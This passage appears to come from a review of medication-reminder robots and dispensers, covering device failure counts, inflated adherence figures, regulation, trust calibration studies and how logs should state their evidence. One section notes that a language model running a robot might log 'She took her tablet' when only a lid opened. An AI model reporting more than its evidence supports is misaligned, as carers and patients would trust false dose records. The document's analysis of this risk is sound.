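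Corbett and colleagues describe MedBuddy's errors but don't count them. The speaker sometimes failed to register that a student had taken her pill and kept reminding her. When a student took a pill late in the evening, MedBuddy sometimes logged it under the following day, which left the dose out of the correct day's record and cancelled the next day's reminders.

Pharmacy data gave a less favourable result for another voice assistant. *Feasibility and effectiveness of a digital voice assistant* (2025) randomly assigned 50 women with osteoporosis to receive either an Alexa device with reminders, videos and quizzes or emailed links to information. The researchers used prescription records to calculate how much of the time each woman had enough medicine, and found no improvement with the device. These records don't show whether the women took their medicine, but unlike MedBuddy's log, they don't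 depend on patients' answers.

Voice assistants often combine medication reminders with other features. In the 2026 trial *Interactive Virtual Assistant for Health Promotion Among Older Adults*, a smart speaker gave people with diabetes medication reminders, glucose-test reminders, health tips and podcasts. A trial like this can test the combined effect of these features but not the effect of the medication reminders alone.

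### Which failures get counted

A few studies count device failures. *An In-home Advanced Robotic System to Manage Elderly Home-care Patients' Medications* (Rantanen, Parkkari and colleagues, 2017) reports on tests of a Finnish robot that speaks a reminder and releases a sachet of tablets when the patient presses a button. In a nursing home, the robot failed to deliver the sachet after 27 of 1,371 alerts (2.0%). Engineers then improved it, and in patients' own homes it failed after 15 of 2,090 alerts (0.7%), or about once every seven weeks of use. A buyer should ask which version of a robot a published figure describes.

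The home patients collected 98.7% of their sachets on time. This figure depends on the robot as well as the patients, because the robot failed to deliver 15 of the 27 sachets that weren't collected on time, and the patients left the other 12 in the machine. When a delivery failed during the trial, an investigator on duty brought the medicine within one to two hours. A buyer needs to know who would bring the medicine if a delivery failed in their home.

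Rantanen and colleagues defined a device failure as a failure to deliver the sachet. This definition doesn't cover missed prompts, such as one a nurse described to them, when a patient didn't take a medicine because the robot's spoken instructions had stopped. Nobody watched the patients swallow the tablets, the study had no comparison group, and the nurses chose patients they considered committed to their treatment. The robot's manufacturer, Evondos, paid for the study.

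Failures may be more common over longer periods. *Novel remote electronic medication supply model for opioid-dependent outpatients with polypharmacy* followed two patients with a home dispenser for 659 and 953 days. Technical errors affected 92 doses (4.0% of one patient's and 7.2% of the other's), while the patients forgot only four. Pharmacists or technicians could fix 85 of the errors remotely, but seven needed a home visit. Two patients are too few to establish a typical error rate.

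The table compares the studies that measured adherence and describe device problems.

| Study | Comparison | How adherence was measured | Device failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadbent and colleagues, robot | Usual care, 60 people | Electronic inhalers in both groups | Half the robots had faults; no count of wrong prompts |
| Arain and colleagues, dispenser | Usual pillboxes and packs, 50 people | Dispenser log in one group, paper calendars in the other | Gaps in records mentioned, not counted |
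| Corbett and colleagues, voice assistant | None, 25 people | Students' reports | Speech and logging errors described, not counted |
| Rantanen and colleagues, dispensing robot | None, 44 people | Robot's log of sachets removed | Failed deliveries counted; silent prompts not |

*Effect of robot for medication management* (Kajander-Unkuri, Vaismoradi and colleagues, 2023), another study of an Evondos robot, measured staff time, not adherence. It compared 64 home-care clients who received the robot with 46 in an area that didn't use it. Medication visits to the robot group fell from 878 over five weekdays to 66 over the same number of days two months later, while visits to the other group hardly changed. This saves a lot of staff time, but it also gives staff far fewer chances to notice a tablet on the floor. Staff didn't offer the robot to people with memory disorders, so the study can't show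 whether it would be safe to cut visits to them.

### Adherence figures from the manufacturer's own log

When a manufacturer advertises 98% adherence, the figure may mean only that users removed 98% of doses from the machine. Dispensing and adherence are easily confused. A 2026 study of data from Medherent, a wall-mounted dispenser for people with serious mental illness, is carefully titled *Medication Dispensing Patterns Among Individuals With Serious Mental Illness*, but describes the product as an "adherence monitoring" platform.

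The figure also depends on whose doses it includes. Suppose 100 people try a dispenser and 30 give it up within a month. If the other 70 remove 98% of their doses, the manufacturer can report 98%. But if the 30 who gave up take only 60% of theirs, the average for all 100 is about 87%. Rantanen and colleagues excluded from their results two home patients who had stopped early, one from lack of trust and the other from fear of technology.

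Days when the device isn't recording can be left out of the results in the same way. In the two-patient study, the dispenser released one patient's dose on schedule on 843 days, or about 92% of the days it monitored. She had the device for 953 days, but technical problems left gaps in the record. Measured against all 953 days, the rate is 88%.

Percentages can also be ambiguous. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Medication Management for Older Adults*, a 2026 review, cites a 28% increase in adherence with personalised AI alerts. If adherence started at 50%, it could have risen to 64% or, if the increase is in percentage points, to 78%. A buyer should ask what adherence was before and after, and how the researchers measured it.

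The people tested may also differ from the buyer. *A Systematic Review on Pill and Medication Dispensers from a Human-Centered Perspective* describes a study that found very high adherence with a smart pill bottle, but the ten participants were healthy volunteers who took dummy capsules for two weeks.

### Recent reviews and unfinished trials

Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, offer little direct evidence on robots. *Systematic Review of Effects of Medication Dispenser Use by Home-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) covers 25 studies, 11 of them randomised trials. It groups automated dispensers with simple pre-packed medicines, so its overall findings may not apply to a particular machine. *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases* (October 2026) found 19 randomised trials, but only two tested AI systems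 and only five reported adherence.

More evidence on reminder robots is coming. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) was recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks. The researchers want to learn how people use it and what doesn't fit into their day, so the study may provide more evidence about whether people want the robot than about whether its reminders work. UTMB also repeats the manufacturer's figure that 95% of participants in its programme felt less lonely, but this isn't evidence about missed tablets. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Using a Social Robot in Residential Care* (2025) is a plan for a trial of Tessa, the flowerpot-shaped robot, and contains no results.

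### What regulators check

A regulatory mark may rest on less evidence than a buyer would expect. Rantanen and colleagues explain how their robot qualified for the CE mark, which it needed to be sold in the European Union. The robot was a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class under the EU directive then in force, so the manufacturer applied the mark itself after checking that the product met the rules, putting it through a clinical investigation and signing a declaration. Their study of 44 patients assessed the robot's safety and performance for the CE mark, but did not observe whether patients swallowed their tablets.

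The rules have changed since then, but none of those below sets a minimum accuracy for reminders.

| Rules | Proof that reminders are reliable? | Disclosure of error rates? |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) policy on simple medication-reminder software and low-risk wellness products | No. The FDA generally doesn't enforce medical-device requirements for these | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the old directive in 2021 | Partly. The manufacturer must show that a medical device performs as intended | No specific duty to publish reminder error rates |
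| EU AI Act | Only for "high-risk" systems, which must be suitably accurate | High-risk systems must come with stated accuracy levels |
| EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027 | No. It concerns the safety of the machine | No |
| ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, first published in 2014 | No. It mainly concerns injuries, such as those from collisions | No |

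How regulators classify a robot depends largely on what the manufacturer says it is for. A robot sold as a companion that also gives reminders may not count as a medical device. In the United States, a dispenser that releases prescribed medicine and records the event for a clinician falls into a stricter category than a reminder app. In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions usually falls above Class I and needs assessment by an outside body.

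That classification also affects whether the AI Act's accuracy rules apply. AI in a medical device is high-risk under the Act if the device needs an outside assessment, so the maker of a Class I reminder robot would normally not have to state its accuracy. These rules were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. Buyers should check which date now applies.

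Even a stated accuracy level may be for the wrong task, such as recognising speech. A buyer can learn more by asking the manufacturer how many prompts were due in real homes and how many of those the robot missed. The buyer can also ask how often the robot's log showed a dose as taken when a person had confirmed that the patient missed it.

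## Measuring whether people trust the robot too much or too little

Trials and audits can show how often a robot is right. To find out how often people expect it to be right, researchers either ask them how much they trust it or watch what they do when it speaks, and the two methods can give different results.

### What questionnaires measure

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is a questionnaire about robots. In the version used in *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), participants rated a robot from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very") on items covering five qualities. Reliability and competence make up performance trust, while ethics, transparency and benevolence make up moral trust. People can also mark an item as not fitting the robot.

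Older adults seem to find the moral items odd. In *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, Falcon, Hu and Rogers (2026) gave the MDMT and two other questionnaires to 12 people aged 62 to 81, before and after they spent time with a Stretch, the same make of robot as Robbie. Words such as "sincere" and "moral" didn't match the participants' reasons for trusting a robot, and they thought "reliable", "consistent" and "predictable" made more sense. The researchers concluded that questionnaires should ask about a particular task.

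Answers to a general question about trust can be hard to interpret. A daughter who gives the robot 6 out of 7 for reliability may be thinking of its punctual prompts and not of its log. Her 6 also can't be compared with an error rate, because nobody knows what percentage it represents. It would be better to ask her, "Of the next 20 doses the robot logs as taken, how many will your mother really have taken?" If she says 19 and an audit finds that her mother took 17, the daughter overtrusts the log.

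Questions about machines in general are even less useful. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, gave military cadets, students and older adults a 16-item scale of complacency towards everyday automation such as cash machines. The groups' average scores were nearly identical, at 51.6, 51.5 and 50.6 out of 80. But when the same people read short stories about particular devices, their trust depended on a combination of the kind of device, how well it worked, what it did and which group they belonged to.

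### Behaviour when the robot is right and when it is wrong

People's behavior can change even when their ratings don't. In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012) asked 45 students and 45 people aged 64 to 83, none of whom had diabetes, to answer 30 questions about managing it. Two of the three groups received advice from a simulated smartphone app that was right 20 times out of 30. They could "peek" at the other possible answers before agreeing or disagreeing with the advice. Of these two groups, one saw a smiling doctor beside the advice and the other saw a picture of gears.

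The picture of the doctor affected trust ratings mainly among the younger adults, but it affected how much both age groups depended on the app. A questionnaire alone would have largely missed the effect on the older adults. The app was equally accurate with either picture, so the picture of the doctor gave nobody a good reason to depend on the app more.

Counting how often people follow a robot isn't enough either. In a made-up example, Ruth and Joan each get 100 prompts from the same model of robot, which is right 90 times. The other ten times, it tells them to take a tablet they have already taken, and they could spot the mistake by checking the pillbox for an empty compartment.

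| | Acted on correct prompts | Acted on wrong prompts | Acted on in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90 of 100 |
| Joan | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90 of 100 |

Both women act on 90% of the prompts from a robot that is right 90% of the time, so their totals make both look perfectly calibrated. But Joan takes ten double doses and ignores ten prompts she should have acted on, while Ruth makes four mistakes. A researcher who recorded only their responses to correct prompts would see that Joan acted on 89% of them and Ruth on 98%. The researcher would conclude that Joan trusts the robot too little, but encouraging her to trust it more wouldn't stop the double doses.

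A person can act on a wrong prompt without overtrusting the robot. If Joan had no pillbox and couldn't remember her last tablet, she might know that the robot is wrong one time in ten and still be unable to tell which time. The researcher also needs to record whether she could have checked and whether she did, as Pak and colleagues did with peeking. The researcher needs the same records for the robot's silences, with separate counts for the times nothing was due and the times the robot missed a dose.

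Robot errors are hard to study in real homes. If a robot is wrong in only 3% of its prompts, researchers have few chances to see how people respond to errors, and they cannot ethically program it to offer a patient a second dose of a blood thinner. They can use dummy tablets, but participants then face less risk from a mistake. Or they can wait for real errors, identify them through an audit, and record how people responded.

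### When the robot contradicts the user's memory

Wang and colleagues tested what people would do if a robot and its user disagreed about a medicine. They recruited 187 people online and analysed the answers of the 176 who finished and passed the attention checks. Each participant watched one video, filmed from the user's point of view, in which a talking robot head called Furhat acts as a family's healthcare assistant. The user comes home from a mindfulness class and asks the robot to record it. The robot does so, then announces that it is 4 PM and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers it being due at 5 PM.

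The video had four versions. In two, the robot explained its record when the user questioned it, and in the other two it just stated the information. The researchers also varied the robot's friendliness. The friendlier robot greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured as it spoke.

Participants then imagined being the user and said whether and when they would take the medicine. Of these, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, one would not take the medicine, and nine gave some other answer. Among the 166 who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot, well above an even split (P < .001).

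After choosing, the participants listed possible reasons for the disagreement and picked the likeliest. The table shows the four most common kinds of reason.

| Likeliest reason | People | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user's mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| A clock change, such as daylight saving | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| Something about the robot, such as a malfunction | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Somebody else changed the robot's information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

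Explaining the record reduced the share of people who blamed the user from half to 22%, and raised the share who thought somebody else had changed the information from 5% to 35%.

The explanation had less effect on what people did. Of those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the robot that explained itself and 73% followed the one that didn't. This difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. The range of effects compatible with the results, calculated from the published counts, runs from an explanation making people 25 percentage points less likely to follow the robot to making them 3 points more likely. Friendliness had a similarly uncertain effect, with 74% following the friendlier robot and 62% the other.

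People who followed the robot gave it an average MDMT score of 4.68 for performance trust, not significantly higher than the 4.25 from people who kept to the time they remembered. The nine people who gave another answer had the highest average, 5.1, but nine is too few to conclude much from.

### Was it overtrust?

Wang and colleagues conclude that people tended to overtrust the robot. Their experiment can't establish this because they never say which time was correct for the dose. If a doctor had moved it to 4 PM, the 113 people who followed the robot made the right choice, and the 53 who didn't may have trusted it too little. Following the robot could be sensible even for someone who didn't know of such a change, since people forget changes to their medicines.

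The 16 people who blamed the robot and still followed it seem to be better, but still uncertain, evidence of overtrust. The researchers counted "settings were updated" as a robot-related reason, and an updated setting may well be correct. People also chose a time before they were asked for reasons, so some may not have suspected a fault until afterwards. Anyone who did suspect one might have thought that taking a tablet an hour early would do no harm.

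The explanation itself probably caused much of the shift in blame. In it, the robot mentioned an iPad and the family sharing account, then said that the latest schedule showed 4 PM. Participants who concluded that a relative had changed the time were drawing the obvious inference from this. The result shows that people listen to an explanation, but not that explanations generally help them spot a faulty record.

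The participants also watched one short video and imagined themselves in a stranger's place, rather than making decisions as patients about their own medicines. Their average age was 41. They could not check a pharmacy label or phone anyone, which a real user might do first.

Adding a pharmacy label would make the same experiment a much better test of overtrust. The label would match the time the robot gives in half of the videos and the time the user remembers in the other half, and participants could ask to see it. The researchers could then count how many participants followed a robot that was wrong, how many rejected one that was right, and how many looked at the label first.

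### Age and an unreliable medication aid

*A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users* (Ho, Kiff and colleagues, 2005) summarises an older experiment that did have right answers. The experiment comes from the research behind Ho's 2005 doctoral thesis at the University of Calgary, *Age differences in trust and reliance of a medication management system*. Older and younger adults followed a simulated medication schedule while a computer told them what to take, when and at what dose. Sometimes the computer gave no reminder when a medicine was due, or stated the wrong dose.

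The older adults trusted the computer more and made more mistakes as a result. They were more likely to miss a medicine when it stayed silent and to take a wrong dose when it recommended one. These mistakes were more common when the computer was right more often, but still frequent when it was right only 67.5% of the time. The summary gives no error counts, so it doesn't show how big the age difference was.

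The older adults monitored the computer at least as much as the younger ones did, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the explanation. Ho and colleagues point to working memory and workload. Someone who can't keep the correct dose in mind has nothing to compare the computer's instruction with, however often they look at it. Doctors can have a similar problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes experiments in which people followed wrong advice from prescribing software even though they had looked at enough information to recognize the error. It also notes that the more accurate such software is, the less likely people are to catch its rare errors.

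Ho published an article with Wheatley and Scialfa in the same year as the thesis, with the same title. Later researchers disagree about what it found. Pak, Rovira and colleagues cite it as evidence that older adults are more complacent about automation, but others cite it as evidence that older and younger adults use automation in similar ways.

Research on other machines is just as mixed. In flight simulations that Ho and colleagues review, older adults missed more automation failures than younger ones when they had three tasks at once, but not when they had one or two. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, a study of signals automated cars show pedestrians, found that older people lowered their ratings less after repeated malfunctions. But in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability* (McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2003), 90 people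 searched X-ray images of luggage, some with an automated aid, and the aid improved detection only for the young. The older adults seem to have used it too little.

Age is a poor substitute for measuring how well each patient notices the robot's mistakes. A patient with a good memory who takes one tablet a day may notice a wrong prompt at once, while another of the same age who takes nine medicines and looks after her husband may not notice it.

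Sceptical opinions don't guarantee careful behaviour. Medical Economics (2024) reported that most people in a US poll of 3,379 adults aged 50 to 101 were wary of health information from AI. According to MLO's *Most older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*, 74% would have little or no trust in it. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* points out that older adults are more negative about self-driving cars in surveys, but tend to depend on automation too much in experiments.

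### Advice about supplements

*I am Robot, Your Health Adviser for Older Adults* (Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues, 2023) tested older adults' trust in health advice from a robot they could talk to. Thirty people aged 60 to 80 came to a laboratory furnished as a home. An actor playing a pharmacy dispenser gave each person two boxes of pretend supplements, chosen to suit symptoms they had reported, and told them to ask NAO, a small humanoid robot, about the supplements. The robot answered everyone's questions, and for half of the participants it also recommended a third supplement that the dispenser had not mentioned.

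Trust in the robot's advice on supplements hardly changed in either group, although the researchers had expected people to trust the robot more if it gave only information. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Giorgi and colleagues measured intended compliance by asking the 15 people who heard the recommendation how far they agreed that they would have taken the supplement if it had been real. On average, they agreed moderately and reported moderate trust in the advice. The researchers say this supports their hypothesis that trust is related to compliance, but two similar averages don't show that the people who trusted the robot more were also more willing to take the supplement.

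The experiment also can't show whether this trust was calibrated. The robot drew its answers from public health-service information and never gave deliberately wrong advice, so participants had no error to catch. The dispenser had introduced the robot as a professional health adviser, which gave participants who believed the introduction a reason to trust the robot before it spoke.

Participants also rated how much they would trust a robot's advice on prescription medicines, which this robot never discussed. Average trust fell from 4.5 out of 7 before the conversation to 3.5 after it among people who had received only information. It fell by about half a point, not a significant change, among those who had also received a recommendation. The researchers suggest that the recommendation protected trust, but the difference between the two falls could easily be chance (P = .50).

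Older adults can tell a more accurate robot from a less accurate one if the errors are obvious. In *Older Adults’ Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions*, Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025) had 23 people play a game with two robots, one of which kept making mistakes that the other corrected. Participants trusted the accurate robot more, although many preferred whichever robot they found better looking or more human in its mistakes. Errors may be harder to notice with a reminder robot, because no second robot corrects it when it logs an untaken tablet as taken.

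### What older adults say they want

Interviews can show which jobs people would give a robot, though they can't measure calibration. For *Older Adults’ Medication Management in the Home*, Prakash, Beer and colleagues interviewed 12 people aged 68 to 79 after a human-sized robot called PR2 had driven up and handed them a medicine bottle. The participants preferred a robot to a person for medication reminders, but preferred a person for deciding which medicine to take and helping them take it. They had no clear preference about who should bring it.

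Nine of the 12 people wanted the robot to remind them even if it interrupted something, though some said it would depend on the situation. Half wanted it to be very insistent. One wanted it to "stand right there until I took the medication", while others wanted only a friendly reminder.

The participants worried about reliability even though the robot had delivered the bottle without a mistake. They asked how the robot would know the right medicine and the right time. All 12 wanted it to bring the whole bottle rather than a single pill, at least while they could open the bottle themselves. One wanted to be able to look at the bottle and say, "Oh yeah, this is my high cholesterol medicine," which would be a check that didn't depend on the robot.

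People who already receive care mention more than accuracy. In Stuck and Rogers (2018), *Older Adults’ Perceptions of Supporting Factors of Trust*, they said their trust in a robot carer would depend on its professional skills, personal traits and communication. They mentioned benevolence and companionship, which seems to conflict with what Falcon and colleagues heard. The answers may differ because Stuck and Rogers asked about intimate tasks such as bathing as well as medicines, whereas Falcon's participants had just watched a robot do household jobs.

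In many homes, the carer's trust matters most. *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*, a review, found that older people who distrusted a technology often left it to their carers to understand, though in some studies older people considered technology safer and more reliable than humans. A researcher who questions only the patient could miss, for example, a daughter who never opens the pillbox to check it because she trusts the robot's log.

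### The cost of trusting too little

People often underrate machines that make occasional mistakes. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that they expect automation to be perfect, so a single error counts heavily against it. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* found that recent errors lowered people's trust in a simulated farm vehicle's collision warnings and their estimates of the warnings' reliability. A family may therefore be most sceptical of a robot in the week after seeing it miss a prompt, regardless of its record over the year.

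Undertrust can lead to more missed doses than overtrust. In an invented example, a patient remembers 85 of every 100 doses unaided, and a robot prompts her for 95. If she ignores the robot, she misses 15. If she acts on every prompt but stops keeping track herself, she misses five. If she also keeps track, she should remember about four of those five and miss only one. This assumes that the robot is no more likely to fail on days when she forgets, and it leaves out false prompts, which could lead to double doses.

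Ho and colleagues make a similar argument. They accept that a nearly perfect system makes people complacent, but suggest that occasional complacency may be a lesser evil for older users, who in Ho's experiment relied too much even on a poor system. However, an aid can be so unreliable that people should ignore it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that automation that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time can leave people worse off than no automation.

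Some apparent undertrust is a fair judgement of a badly designed robot. In 2003, Honeywell tested a monitoring and reminder system called I.L.S.A. in the homes of 11 older people. One user complained that it had reminded her to take a medicine she had already taken half an hour earlier. The engineers considered that the system had worked as designed, because she had taken the medicine one minute outside the period it allowed. But she was right that the system had made an error, by the definition of success given earlier for apixaban, under which a robot must not prompt again once the patient has taken her tablet.

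Distrust and overtrust can also reinforce each other. I.L.S.A. telephoned people only if they had not opened their medicine container in time, and they intensely disliked the calls. Several learned to prevent the calls by opening the container on time even when they had decided not to take the medicine. One of them also used the system's adherence report to check whether she had taken her pill, so a false record she had created could easily have misled her.

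### Do reminders weaken unaided memory?

A person who has relied on a robot for a year might be worse at remembering medicines when it breaks down. Forgetting a dose when the robot gives no reminder isn't enough to show this, because she may be relying on the robot to keep track and could start doing it herself again if she knew it was broken.

Two small studies looked at what happened after reminders stopped. Honeywell monitored I.L.S.A.'s users for two weeks after switching off the reminders, and those who had responded well to the system tended to keep remembering on their own. In Zárate-Bravo and colleagues' trial of the whistling parakeet, adherence after the reminders stopped was four points below its starting level, but with only eight people in the group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

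Another difference is that the parakeet whistled for every dose, while I.L.S.A.'s users could avoid a call by remembering first. I.L.S.A.'s design might preserve the habit of remembering, but the sample was too small to show this, and some users avoided the calls without taking the medicine.

To test properly whether a robot's reminders weaken people's ability to remember doses without help, researchers would randomly assign people to a robot that always prompts, a robot that prompts only after a delay, or no robot. After several months, they would switch off the robots, tell everyone they had done so, and count tablets in all three groups. They would need to choose medicines for which a few missed doses do little harm, and have a carer ready to step in. The reminders would have weakened this ability if people who had lived with a robot then missed more doses than people who never had one.

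## Telling people what the robot knows and how often it is right

A robot usually doesn't have enough evidence to record "dose taken" in a medication log. When the apixaban patient's daughter reads that entry at work, she can't tell whether the robot heard her mother say yes, detected an open lid or only played the reminder. If the entry includes the robot's evidence, she can decide whether to phone.

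### Words that match the evidence

| What the robot has to go on | What it can truthfully say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It played the prompt | "I reminded you at 8:00" | Whether she heard it |
| She answered yes | "You told me at 8:05 that you took it" | Whether she remembered correctly |
| The lid switch moved | "The box opened at 8:04" | Who opened it, and whether a tablet came out |
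| The compartment is empty | "The morning tablet has left the box. I cannot tell whether you swallowed it" | Where the tablet went |
| Her daughter entered what she saw | "Your daughter saw you take it at 8:06" | Very little |
| No answer and no sensor data | "I don't know whether you took it" | Whether she took it or missed it |

The carer's record should show the same evidence beside one of the four entries defined earlier: "taken", "missed", "refused" or "not known". If the household has agreed that an empty compartment counts as a taken dose, the entry could read "Taken. Compartment empty at 8:10. Nobody saw her swallow." If the person only said yes, it should read "Not known. She said yes at 8:05. Nobody has checked the box." When the robot has been offline, the app should show "No data from 8:00 to 11:30" instead of a blank, because a carer who relies on the absence of alerts will assume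 a blank means all is well.

An experiment with a software agent suggests that precise descriptions help people catch errors. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game. In each recording, a person described a puzzle piece, and an AI model chose one and reported what it had done. Its reports often just repeated the person's vague description. People who saw only these reports, and not the board, accepted 78% of the wrong choices and 79% of the right ones, so the reports did not help them tell the two apart. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, people accepted 57% of the wrong choices and still 79% of the right ones.

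Expressions of doubt reduced acceptance of wrong choices further, to 36%, when the researchers added them only to the choices they knew were wrong. A real system doesn't have that information. When the researchers added doubt according to the model's own uncertainty instead, people accepted 50% of the wrong choices and only 60% of the right ones, which was no clear improvement on the precise description alone.

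GPT-4.1 was right only 36% of the time in these recordings, and the participants had nothing at stake, so the percentages won't apply to a medication log. But the experiment supports describing the evidence every time and adding a warning only when the robot has a specific reason to, such as a lid switch that has stopped responding. Putting "I may be wrong" under every entry can't help the daughter decide which one to check.

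Language models don't reliably express uncertainty. In tests on the same puzzle, Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-5 responded to 16.7% of instructions with a request for clarification, and GPT-5.5 to 6.2%. If a language model runs the robot, fixed rules should therefore determine what the robot says about each event, so that when the lid opens it always says "The box opened" and never "She took her tablet".

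### Robots that state their confidence

A robot can also express doubt through its manner. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, had 40 Swedish high-school students discuss true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a talking robot. The students sided with the robot's answer 94.4% of the time when it acted certain, 82.6% when neutral and 71.4% when uncertain. But the researchers varied its certainty only on questions it got right, so acting uncertain made students less likely to accept correct answers. The experiment can't show whether it would also have made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

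Displaying a machine's confidence can raise people's trust in it without making that trust more accurate. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) found that pedestrians felt safer and trusted an automated vehicle more when it displayed its confidence, particularly when that confidence was high. It also cites a study in which people had mixed views on the usefulness of such displays on delivery robots. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* offers better evidence of calibration, because people's over-reliance and under-reliance on the machine both fell while their trust rose. It attributes this to confidence scores that closely matched the machine's accuracy.

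An earlier experiment shows how a robot can calculate such a score. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid with debris and craters. They could switch at any time between steering it themselves and letting it drive. Before some tasks, the robot reported how confident it was, using a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

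To calculate its confidence, the robot simulated each task 100 times. Every move cost 1 point, reaching the goal earned 100 and falling into a crater cost 100. Suppose 80 runs end with 75 points each and 20 end with −100 (invented, rounded figures). Multiplying each result by its share of the runs gives gains of *G* = 0.8 × 75 = 60 and losses of *L* = 0.2 × 100 = 20. The confidence score compares the two:

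score = (*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*) = (60 − 20) / (60 + 20) = 0.5

A score near +1 means the robot predicts it will do far better than required, and a score near −1 means it predicts it will do far worse. In the experiment, 0.5 counted as "good" confidence.

This formula is the simplest form of the one in Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, a later paper on the same method. The formula that Conlon and colleagues printed is different:

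2 / (1 + e^(*G*/*L*)) − 1

With the same figures, it gives about −0.90, or "very bad" confidence, for a robot that succeeds four times out of five. The sign appears to be reversed. An earlier paper, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), confirms that +1 should mean complete confidence and −1 none.

The printed formula is missing a logarithm as well as a minus sign. Israelsen and Ahmed have −log(*G*/*L*) where the 2022 paper has *G*/*L*. If only the minus sign were restored, a robot with equal gains and losses would score 0.46, or "good", when it should score 0, or "fair". Counting the losses as a negative number, as another equation in the 2022 paper does, would not fix the formula either. The score could then never fall below 0, yet some participants received calculated reports of "bad" confidence. The error is probably only in the printed paper. If the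 robot had reported its confidence backwards, people would have let it drive on the hardest tasks, and failures should have risen.

Participants failed significantly less often with the calculated reports than with none. They also gave up on more tasks, so some of the avoided failures were abandoned tasks. Their stated trust, measured with the performance part of the MDMT, did not rise significantly (P = .06 for capability and .25 for reliability). This is acceptable, because a robot that reports it will struggle with a task should not gain trust for that task.

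The software picked some participants' reports at random, and people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. An inaccurate statement of confidence could therefore do more harm than no statement. A reminder robot's statement would be hard to get right, because a simulation covers only the failures its designers included. The navigation robot's simulation included every crater, but a reminder robot is unlikely to have a good model of how often a particular patient leaves a tablet on a saucer instead of taking it, so its users need an error rate from outside checks.

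### Error rates as counts

Suppose carers in many homes checked 400 entries marked "taken" and found 12 wrong. The manufacturer could tell families, "In checks from January to March, 3 of every 100 'taken' entries were wrong and 97 were right."

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient decision aids, recommends stating which group a figure refers to and what period it covers. "The robot has a 3% error rate" omits both, so a reader could take it to mean 3% of prompts, days or homes. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* recommends giving the number of bad outcomes first, then the matching number of good ones. People in that research preferred to see only the good outcomes, but may have understood the figures less well when they did.

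The format also affects how large a risk seems. The COVID-19 research found that percentages gave people the most consistent impression but made the risk seem lowest. "3 out of 100" seems larger, and "1 in 33" larger still. The researchers suggest combining a percentage with a count, so "3 in 100 (3%)" is a reasonable compromise. *Beyond Fracture Probability* warns that people can see "10 out of 100" and "1 out of 10" as different risks, so a leaflet that compares two robots should use "out of 100" for both.

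A picture may help people who find numbers difficult. *Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks* (Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer, 2009) tested icon arrays, grids of small symbols with the affected ones marked, on 59 people aged 62 to 77 and 112 students. The arrays improved understanding, including among people with weak number skills. A printed sheet for the robot could show 100 tablets with three crossed out.

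Counts are less helpful when people have to do further calculations with them. Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues report in *Natural Frequencies Do Not Foster Public Understanding of Medical Test Results* that presenting test results as counts helps at most a fifth of patients and health-service users. Interpreting a test result means combining several figures, such as how many people have the disease and how many of them test positive. This is harder than reading a single probability, which Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) review as a separate kind of task in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*.

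Families should therefore get the final answers rather than the figures needed to calculate them. They also need the error rate for missed doses. If the same checks found 40 missed doses and the robot had logged 12 of them as taken, the leaflet should add, "Of 40 doses that people missed, the robot recorded 12 as taken." Giving this as "30 in 100" would hide how few missed doses the carers found. Even if the checks were independent of one another, the true figure could be from about 17 to 47 in 100.

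### Showing the limits at setup

A demonstration can make these limits easier to remember. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. People should be less likely to overtrust the robot after seeing where it fails, and less likely to undertrust it after seeing what it does well.

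A household could test the robot with mints in the pillbox instead of medicine. For example, the patient's daughter opens the morning compartment, closes it without taking anything out and checks the log. Next she takes out a mint, leaves it on a saucer and checks the log again. Her mother checks whether she can hear a prompt from the bedroom with the door shut. Finally, they switch off the internet router to see what the app shows when the robot loses its connection. They should also let the robot give a few prompts correctly, so that the mother doesn't conclude it is useless.

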